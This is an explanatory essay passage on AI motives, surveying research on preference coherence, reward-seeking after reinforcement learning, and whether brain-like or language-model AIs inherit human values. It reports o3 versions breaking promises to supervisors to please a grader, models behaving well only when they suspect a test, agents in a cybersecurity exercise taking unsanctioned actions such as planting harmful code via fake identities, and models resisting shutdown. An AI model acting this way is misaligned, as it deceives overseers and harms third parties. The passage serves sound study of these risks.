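Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list and made each one the middle rung of a seven-rung ladder, which ran from a much worse version of the outcome to a much better one. They asked each model to choose between every rung and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, and swapped the order of the options half the time. A coherent model should choose a better rung at least as often as a worse one. For example, a model passes if it chooses the seven rungs, from worst to best, over a certain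 statement 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time. If the fifth figure were 48, the model would fail, because it would choose the fifth rung less often than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model took 3,000 of these tests.

A badly written ladder could make a coherent model fail, so Ajayi and colleagues had another model check the order of the rungs and discarded 46 of their 146 ladders. When the models they tested saw two rungs of the same ladder side by side, they also agreed with the order 97 per cent of the time on average. They were much less reliable when comparing the rungs with something else.

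| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (the smallest GPT-5.4 model) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

"Reasoning" here means the model works through the question in writing before it answers. Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size made less difference. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 60 per cent without reasoning.

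The ladder test is much stricter than Mazeika's method, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Mazeika's finding that coherence rises with scale. Each ladder has six steps from one rung to the next, and a model fails if its choices dip at any of them. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each step right would pass 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), which is about GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. GPT-5.4's score corresponds to about 91.5 per cent per step, so both models may get most steps right. Mazeika's method uses a utility function built from bell curves, which treats an occasional dip as noise, so the same model can look coherent by that method but incoherent on the ladders.

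The two studies also test different abilities. A model with no stable view of what makes an outcome good could still rank 500 statements without cycles if it reacted to each one in a fixed way. The fitted numbers cover only the outcomes on the list, so they don't predict how the model would rank a better or worse version of one of them. Ladders test this directly, which makes them more relevant to how a model would behave in situations its developers never tried.

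The ladder scores have their own weakness, because a model passes if its preference for the generator never falls as the rungs improve, even if it never rises either. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58 per cent of its comparisons showed a clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Flat preferences could be sensible if the other statement described something so good that no generator could compete with it, but they could also mean that the model gave too little weight to the generator's quality. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have raised its score.

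Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of the time on questions about life and species, but only 39 per cent on personal freedom and 43 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the disagreements in the writing they learned from. This is plausible, but only three of the 100 ladders concerned personal freedom and one concerned religion.

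Training after pretraining seems to matter a great deal. GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1 per cent of the time after pretraining alone, compared with 79.5 per cent for the fully trained version without reasoning. Part of the gap may come from a difference in measurement, because Ajayi and colleagues read the pretrained model's preferences from its probabilities instead of counting its answers, and probabilities can reveal much smaller dips.

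### Consistent errors and random errors

Someone who always makes the same mistake is coherent in another sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

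Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average.

Suppose Ben drives a taxi and is supposed to stop exactly at the passenger's door. At first, he stops 2 metres past the door on half his trips and 14 metres past it on the rest. His average is 8 metres past the door, so his squared bias is 64. Every stop is 6 metres from that average, so his variance is 36. His total error is the sum of the two, 100, and his incoherence, the share that comes from variance, is 36 per cent. After practice, he stops exactly at the door half the time and 10 metres past it the other half. His average is now 5 metres past the door, and every stop is 5 metres from that average, so his squared bias and his variance are both 25. His total error has halved to 50, but his incoherence has risen to 50 per cent. A larger share of his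 error is now random, even though he has become both less biased and less erratic.

A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves more randomly. Hägele and colleagues used the measure to compare models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and they adapted the formula for multiple-choice questions, where there is no distance between answers.

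Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every kind of task. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, even though they were about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only because models reason for longer about hard questions. However, giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of them, perhaps because they had more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced it, since the variance of an average of ten independent answers is a tenth of the variance of one. An AI agent usually can't do this when it acts in the real world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

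Among Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones were less incoherent than the smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

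Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, premise 4 would be less of a worry, although industrial accidents can still kill people.

However, errors on a test reveal little about motives. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a mistaken belief about chemistry, not a harmful goal. Random errors don't show that a model has no goal, either, since a chess player who makes different mistakes in every game still wants to win. A system could also pursue a harmful goal clumsily for years and then succeed once.

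The tasks also had clear correct answers, so there was little difference between what the tests rewarded and what people wanted, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to account for most of the error, because other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong goal more consistently.

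### What reinforcement learning favours

In reinforcement learning, a model's score usually comes from a *grader*, an automated process that judges its work. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

To tell them apart, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave models false beliefs about what their grader rewarded (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might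 have disbelieved a statement of the grader's preferences in its instructions, or recognised a test.

They then gave both copies a programming task that forced each to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. They did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
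|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on the grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, where the documents described preferences about trivial matters such as quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. The versions differed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any document.

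This is a worrying change in the content of a model's goals. But the later versions had also received more reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the change to capability alone. They also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

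In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what will score well and acting on it. The game-playing system that moved in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because graders would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. It might cheat if it believed no grader was watching.

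The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more reward-seeking.

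### Why some traits spread

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, helps explain why training can spread a trait that nobody chose. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers from a model mention the grader, and that these answers score 0.6 on average, while the others score 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the share that mention the grader will rise to 12/52, or 23 per cent, after one round. If the gap in scores lasts, it will reach 61 per cent after ten rounds.

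Mentioning the grader can be correlated with higher scores without causing them. For example, more careful answers might score better and also mention the grader more often. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind, in which traits correlated with reward became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer. The Price equation closely matched both changes.

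Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses simulated training environments to explore whether more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as pleasing the grader. Considering what the grader wants can help a model with programming, medical advice and customer service, whereas writing tidy code helps only with programming. The simulations assume that what a model learns carries over between environments according to how similar they are, which may be too simple a picture of real training.

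If varied training does have this effect, some of the training that makes models more generally capable could also make them more reward-seeking. Capability and goals would then be linked through the method of training, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

### Training for better goals

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to encourage traits they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented OpenAI's usual mixture with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of reinforcement learning without the extra material. A model trained on these traits only in conversations about health also behaved better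 in other areas.

The training also made good behaviour harder to undo. Instructions to play a harmful character had less effect on the new model, but it still followed instructions that made it more helpful. It was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice. For that test, however, the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

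Firmness is desirable here because the traits are good and one of them is openness to correction. But the same firmness would make a model with bad goals harder to fix. Mazeika and colleagues measured larger models' reluctance to have their values changed, and whether that reluctance is good or bad depends on the values.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but the effects were much weaker in other models. They suggest that their training material may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Højmark and colleagues raise a problem with safety tests in general. A model that had learned only that graders reward honesty would also score higher on honesty, so higher scores alone can't show that its goals have improved.

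Tests of misbehaviour have the same problem, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users', took it for a test, and sided with the users. Counts of misbehaviour in more realistic settings are also hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software, using fake online identities to win approval for it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. A lower count could reflect better goals, fewer runs, or a model's suspicion that it was being tested.

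## Whether minds built like ours would share our motives

Today's language models work very differently from a human brain. Future AI might work more like one, and some people expect such an AI to want much of what we want. Their argument goes like this:

- Human motives come from features of human minds.
- An artificial mind could have those features.
- So an artificial mind that had them would have many of our motives.

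The argument concerns minds that somebody builds to resemble ours, so it is not weakened even if human-like minds are rare among all possible minds. But it leaves open which features our motives come from. If they come from a part of the brain that engineers don't need to copy, an AI could think much as we do but have entirely different motives.

If an AI is modelled on a human mind, we might predict its goals from that human's goals. Bostrom calls this "predictability through inheritance". It works best for a whole brain emulation. To emulate a woman named Ana, engineers would scan her brain in fine detail, work out how each part affects the others, and run the result as a program. If they made no mistakes, the program would love Ana's sister and dread the dentist as much as Ana does. Bostrom thinks an emulation might keep some of its motives even after engineers made it superintelligent.

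He also warns that the copying, or later changes to the emulation, could easily corrupt those motives. For example, a scan that recorded every connection between Ana's neurons but missed some of the chemistry that regulates her moods might produce someone with all of her memories but little of her patience. Engineers could check the memories in an afternoon, but they might not notice the missing patience until something went wrong.

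### Four kinds of resemblance

An artificial mind could resemble ours in its brain structure, its innate drives, its upbringing and experience, or its outward behaviour. An exact emulation would share all four with us, so we could learn little from it about which of them produces motives like ours. Most other designs would share only one or two.

Outward behaviour is the easiest to observe and the least reliable guide. It results from motives, but very different motives can produce the same behaviour. If a machine did what Ana would do in every possible situation, it would hardly matter whether it shared her motives. But people can observe it only in some situations, and they probably won't include the one in which it has the power to do whatever it likes. (Language models, which learn by imitating human writing, are a special case.)

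Brain structure seems more promising, because it makes us intelligent. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026) that most of this structure has little to do with what we want. He divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. Its output is more or less random at first, but it gradually learns to predict the world and act in it. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what evolution fixed in advance, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the learning subsystem rewards, much as a scoring program does in reinforcement learning.

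On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex learn in roughly the same way, but they learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, and ours rewards high social status. In the same way, one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game earns it points.

Byrnes thinks intelligence depends mostly on a large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with it, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. Four species are too few to prove the point. His two-part model of the brain also resembles the discredited theory that people have a "lizard brain" with newer layers on top, but he rejects that theory's evolutionary story because the earliest vertebrates already had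 simple versions of both parts. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, whose writer had proposed a related idea in 2016, calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis", though the account is still a hypothesis.

### Copying the learner without the drives

If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the part of the brain that makes us intelligent and leave out most of what makes us kind. He sorts the drives they might put in a steering subsystem into three groups. A few are probably necessary for general intelligence, such as curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to human speech. Others are part of human nature but not necessary for intelligence, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty. The rest are drives no animal has ever had, such as one to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

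Byrnes expects developers to include the first group because their systems won't work without it, and then to add whatever new drives suit the job. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces compassion, and an AI company doesn't need to know to build something that makes money. A machine with a drive to increase a bank balance would do useful work until it became clever enough to think of borrowing money it didn't intend to repay, or of hacking into the bank.

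He bases his claim that social instincts are unnecessary for intelligence partly on a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he has known. He says they understood science, language and other people, carried out elaborate plans, and could explain what honour required without being motivated by it. This evidence is anecdotal, and it conflicts with Railton's observation that psychopaths tend to have other cognitive deficits. But a few real exceptions to that tendency would be enough to show that a mind can be generally intelligent without the usual social instincts.

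The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain in two, but draws a much more comforting conclusion. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no goals of its own and is as harmless as a map on a table. Greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, which Hawkins doesn't plan to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build a cortex and leave it unused. A machine that does anything useful will need some source of motivation, and its safety depends on what that source is.

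Byrnes's forecast of what developers will do is the weaker part of his argument. Customers prefer pleasant assistants to ruthless ones, so companies have some commercial reason to learn how kindness works. But to sell a product, they need only a machine that seems kind to customers. His forecast also applies only to brain-like AI, which nobody has built and perhaps nobody will build.

### Upbringing and the mammalian starting point

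A human child responds to loving parents because it has innate drives that make their approval rewarding. A machine without such drives might learn from the same parents only how to predict them. In *Two paths forward*, another post in the same series, Byrnes responds to the common suggestion that we raise an AI as we would raise a child. He answers that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with affection and firm rules from birth, and that the stories often end with serious injuries.

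Upbringing still matters for a mind that has the right drives. Children from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does lasting damage. Byrnes therefore suggests that good motives require both suitable innate drives and suitable experience. He adds that an AI's experience won't end with its upbringing. Parents can shape how their children behave at home, but children who move to a distant city often change their habits and beliefs to suit their new lives. An AI that went on learning after its release would likewise adapt to surroundings its developers did not choose.

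If innate drives are so important, engineers need to know which ones to install. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose starting with those that all mammals share. They think human values have three sources: the emotions of mammals, human powers of thought, and several thousand years of culture. For the emotions, they use a list of seven systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven:

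- seeking, which drives exploration
- rage
- fear
- lust
- care, especially for offspring
- panic and grief, such as a young animal's distress at separation
- play

An AI would start with a rough model of these values and refine it by observing what people do. On this view, much of what makes human values so hard to write down comes from culture, which the AI could learn. A better starting model should also let it learn from fewer examples, and so make fewer mistakes while learning. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that cooks its owners' cat because it knows they need nutritious food but not that they love the cat. A robot that began with some idea of attachment might not need to learn this from experience.

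Sarma and Hay distinguish this *anthropomorphic design* from *anthropomorphic bias*, the habit of assuming that any AI will resemble a person. The distinction is useful because someone can consistently think both that AI won't have human motives by default and that engineers should try to give it some.

The proposal is less clear about whose emotions these would be. Sarma and Hay describe mammalian values both as the AI's first guess at what people care about and as its own initial goals. An AI that knows people feel rage could be a good mediator, but one that feels rage itself could be dangerous. The wolves are also a problem for the second reading, because they have all seven systems, and the ones in Byrnes's examples were raised by humans too. Sarma and Hay could reply that wolves can't think like humans, but a wolf that could plan like a person might well be more dangerous.

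### Five cases

The table compares five minds with an ordinary person such as Ana.

| Mind | Brain structure | Innate drives | Upbringing and experience | Outward behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact emulation of Ana | Same | Same | Same up to the scan | Same at first |
| Emulation of Ana, sped up and edited | Similar | Depends on the edits | Soon very different | Less and less similar |
| Brain-like learner without social drives | Similar | Mostly missing | Could be similar | Could be similar for a time |
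| Human psychopath | Very similar | Some social drives weak or missing | Could be the same | Often similar |
| Intelligent alien | Probably different | Partly similar | Different | Unknown |

The exact emulation would start with Ana's motives, whichever feature of her brain they come from. That is good news only if Ana is a decent person. Her situation would also change immediately. She would have no body to feed, and she might learn that her employer could make a thousand more of her or switch her off. Nobody knows how she would behave in those circumstances, even though we know how she treats people now.

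If engineers then ran the emulation 100 times faster, a ten-minute phone call with Ana's sister would take almost 17 hours of the emulation's time. In a year it would live through a century, most of it without human company at a speed it could enjoy. People's values often change over a few decades, and isolation can damage their minds. The engineers might also edit the emulation, perhaps to remove boredom or homesickness. Each edit could seem harmless while the emulation became less and less like Ana. Byrnes worries that competition in a world with many AIs would give owners reason to replace generous AIs with ruthless ones.

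The brain-like learner without social drives might be much closer to Ana in brain structure than any language model is, and its upbringing might be just as loving. If Byrnes is right, it would still be the least likely of the five to care about anyone.

Psychopaths show how much can depend on a small difference. They have human brains, and most presumably feel hunger, fear and pleasure, but they have little of the compassion and guilt that restrain other people. *Take the Money and Run* reviews experiments in which people chose whether to cooperate for money. Pairs who scored high for psychopathy were more likely than pairs who scored low to both refuse to cooperate. Many participants in such experiments are students with only somewhat psychopathic personalities, so the results may understate the effect of a complete lack of compassion.

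The alien shares neither our brain structure nor our upbringing, but it is also a product of natural selection. Bostrom thinks it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its young. If it came from a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* explains why evolved creatures have such motives. An animal that spits out bitter berries doesn't have to be poisoned to learn that they are bad for it. Its sense of taste prevents a behavior that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Any creature that has to keep itself alive will need some motives like these, but an AI may need none.

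Even when a mind is built like ours, we can overestimate how closely its motives resemble ours. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as human men. The alien would probably want a mate, but not a human one.

### Wanting the same kind of thing

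The alien might share more of our motives than most AIs would and still be dangerous to live near. It would want food for itself, safety for its own young, and perhaps territory that we were using. Sharing a *kind* of motive is different from sharing a goal. If Ana and Ben each want to survive, they have the same kind of motive but different goals, and they are rivals if their lifeboat has room for only one. They would share a goal if they both wanted Ana to survive.

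Status leads to conflict even more reliably, because there is only so much of it. Ana and Ben can both eat well if there is enough food, but they can't both be the most admired person in the room. An AI with a human desire for status would therefore compete with people directly, while an AI with much stranger goals might not.

An exact copy of a person would share her motives but can still be her rival, because both want the same things. If Ana's brain were scanned and emulated, then on the day of the scan she and her emulation would both want to live in Ana's flat, spend her savings and be her sister's closest friend.

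Sarma and Hay are more hopeful about conflicts between people. They borrow negotiation theory's distinction between *positions*, which are what people ask for, and the *values* behind them. Suppose one friend asks for Indian food and another for Italian. If the first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. A superintelligent mediator might find many such solutions that people have missed, though it could not find one if each friend mainly wanted to be the one who decides.

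The most useful motives for an AI to inherit are therefore those directed at other people's welfare, like compassion. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he would copy something like sympathy, which makes a friend's happiness rewarding, and something like the desire for approval. He would leave out the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights, which he thinks the brain produces by reversing sympathy and the desire for approval. He believes engineers could separate some good drives from bad ones, though with side effects, but that others may be inseparable.

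Even an AI that felt sympathy would have to feel it for the right things. Human sympathy seems to start from built-in responses to human faces, voices and touch, and then to extend to other things. Most people feel it for their dogs, few feel it for bacteria, and people disagree about flies. An AI with a very human sort of compassion might care deeply about teddy bears, or care as little about us as we do about bacteria.

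### Ambition among equals

Human motives also include ambition and the wish to dominate others. These seldom end in disaster, partly because no person is stronger than everyone else combined. An ambitious manager has to keep employees from leaving, and a dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors, who could refuse to obey. A superintelligent emulation of the same dictator might be able to do the work of the soldiers and tax collectors itself.

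Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether our better motives would survive such an imbalance, and he presents the two sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people are honest and helpful largely because they want approval and fear the shame of getting caught. Among people of similar power, those motives produce a good deal of cooperation. But a superintelligence could make sure nobody ever caught it, and if it still wanted approval, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

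The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues. Some try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about being liked. He thinks motives like this can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way, which he doesn't think happens automatically.

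Byrnes gives another reason for hope in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers you a button that will destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away to ever affect you, and get your spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody else will ever know. Almost everyone would refuse to press it. Byrnes thinks this is because compassion responds to our own thoughts, so merely knowing about the aliens' deaths would be painful. An AI that loses points only when people catch it misbehaving has no such deterrent, and training may teach it that undetected misbehaviour is rewarded.

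This still doesn't explain why we don't gradually unlearn compassion when we are alone. Byrnes suggests that the brain adjusts its sense of what counts as a fellow creature only when it detects real people nearby. The rest of the time, it uses what it has already learned. If he is right, engineers might be able to copy the mechanism.

However, the button makes the choice unusually stark. Byrnes also notes that people avoid thinking about those who suffer, partly to spare themselves the pain of compassion. Powerful people may find this particularly easy, since they seldom have to meet the people they harm. An AI with human compassion might also learn to avoid thinking about those who suffer.

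### Whether more intelligent people are kinder

If intelligence made people kinder, we might hope that a more intelligent human-like AI would be kinder still. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It combines the results of many studies in 3,543 meta-analyses of the correlations between 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

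Of the five broad personality traits, agreeableness had the fewest and weakest links to ability. One reason seems to be that it combines two traits with opposite links to ability. Compassion had a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability, based on 17 samples and 357,568 people. Politeness tended to go with slightly lower ability, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.16 for two kinds of reasoning.

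A correlation of 0.26 is respectable for psychology, but leaves about 93 per cent of the variation in compassion unexplained (1 − 0.26²). If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also be the more compassionate about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. The figure may also depend heavily on one very large study, Project Talent. Stanek and Ones report in an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, that leaving it out changed most of their results very little, but the results that did change tended to become weaker.

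Studies of behaviour point the same way, with exceptions. Elinder and Erixson (2025) examined records for 1.2 million Swedes and found that those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give to charity, vote and own eco-friendly cars. The pattern held when they compared twins, so family background can't fully explain it. But in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) studied 1,320 people and found that those with higher ability gave less support to all six moral values they were asked about. That needn't mean these people behave worse, since they may be more inclined to question any moral principle.

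The evidence on cooperation is the most relevant to AI, because it suggests why intelligence helps. Much of it comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben play. If both cooperate, they get £3 each, and if neither does, they get £1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets £5. In a single round, Ana gets more by refusing, whatever Ben does.

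Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *p* of another, and that Ben will cooperate until Ana first refuses and never again after that. Ana can expect these totals:

always cooperating: 3 / (1 − p)

always refusing: 5 + p / (1 − p)

If *p* is 0.75, cooperating earns her £12 and refusing earns her £8. If *p* is 0.25, cooperating earns £4 and refusing earns about £5.33. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so a player who thinks ahead will cooperate only if the game is more likely than not to go on.

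More intelligent people seem to cooperate more when their choices have future consequences. A meta-analysis of repeated games at several American colleges, cited in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more for every additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts cooperativeness better than conscientiousness does* (2019), found that intelligence had a large effect on long-run cooperation when players had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses. But *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* notes that groups of more intelligent players did not cooperate significantly more when the game was likely to end soon. It also describes a study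 in which the people who made the most selfish choices had higher IQs, perhaps because they expected no future consequences.

Ana's reason to cooperate depends on Ben's ability to punish her. If he had to cooperate whatever she did, she would earn £5 a round by refusing and £3 by cooperating, however long the game lasted. A superintelligence that people could not resist would be in the same position. To the extent that intelligence makes people cooperative by helping them foresee what cooperation will earn them, a machine with the same foresight would see that it had nothing to gain by cooperating. Charitable giving is harder to explain this way, so foresight is probably not the only reason intelligence makes people cooperative.

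The studies also compare people with other people, nearly all of whom have the usual human drives. Byrnes is reluctant to extend any such pattern far beyond the human range, to a machine with, say, ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold. Extending it is even less safe if the machine's drives are different too. Experience probably makes French drivers better at keeping to the right and British drivers better at keeping to the left, so a study of French drivers alone wouldn't show that experience makes people drive on the right.

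## Whether language models take on motives from human writing

Developers train language models to predict human writing, so a model resembles people mainly in what it writes. It has no body, innate drives or childhood. Its training teaches it a great deal about human motives, and some researchers think it also acquires some of those motives.

Understanding someone's motives doesn't always mean sharing them. A biographer who has studied Napoleon for ten years may be able to guess what he would have done next without having his ambitions. But people who move abroad and learn the language from their neighbours often pick up some of the neighbours' tastes and manners too. Language models could understand the motives in human writing without sharing them, as the biographer does, take them on, as the newcomers do, or do a bit of both.

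### Learning values along with facts

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models inevitably pick up values from human writing. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different forms, too many for any computer to score to find the one that best serves some goal. A language model instead chooses words that are likely to come next, which in human writing depends on the writers' values as well as on facts. Most people who begin a sentence with "Killing innocent people is" go on to condemn it. Similarly, a model that designs a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because a person would be very unlikely to write that. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

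This explains well why models' ordinary answers are decent, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which only concerns what is possible. A system can also narrow its search without moral values. Heylighen estimates that a chess player who considered every line of play would face about 4 × 10^88 of them. Chess programs ignore nearly all of these and still beat every human player, though they evaluate only who is winning. The likely next words in a text depend on the words before them. "Killing innocent people is" might well continue with "the whole point" if a villain in a thriller has just started explaining his plan.

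Heylighen also thinks AI won't want to dominate us, because it didn't evolve by competing for resources and has only "acquired preferences", which come from its training and its users. But if models acquire preferences from human writing, these could include ambition and the fear of death, which people have written about for thousands of years.

Carlsmith is more cautious. He thinks concepts such as honesty are more likely to shape models' motives because models learn them so early in training, though he accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it. He also points out that fairly basic training methods have produced assistants that behave well in many situations unlike their training. He thinks people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should also take this good behaviour into account. When models have deceived people or resisted being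 shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons we can recognise, such as finishing a task. Still, he finds it quite plausible that models' motives would seem very strange to us if we understood them.

In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, another page in the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that imitating people is just one more problem an AI can be good at solving, and doesn't make the AI like a person. They still expect AIs to act as if they want things, because acting that way helps them win, as when a chess program defends its queen without being fond of it.

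Reinforcement learning supports their view to some extent, because it can reward behaviour that human writing doesn't encourage, such as o3's growing attention to what its grader would score highly. But even if a model could imitate people without having anything like their motives, today's models may not work that way.

### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, suggest an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the basic idea of their theory to several earlier writers. They argue that a language model learns to portray a huge range of characters during pretraining. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, the model has to work out what each of them wants. In their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk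 to.

In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model starts by giving a 95 per cent chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 5 per cent chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 50 per cent of the time. After a single example in which the Assistant does this, the chance that it is malicious becomes:

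(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

But if the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a security class, both kinds of programmer would probably have written it. The example would then provide almost no evidence about the Assistant's character, and the chance would stay near 5 per cent.

Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training works exactly like this, but the theory helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that there were 38 US states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It is hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to panic, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon,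 and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

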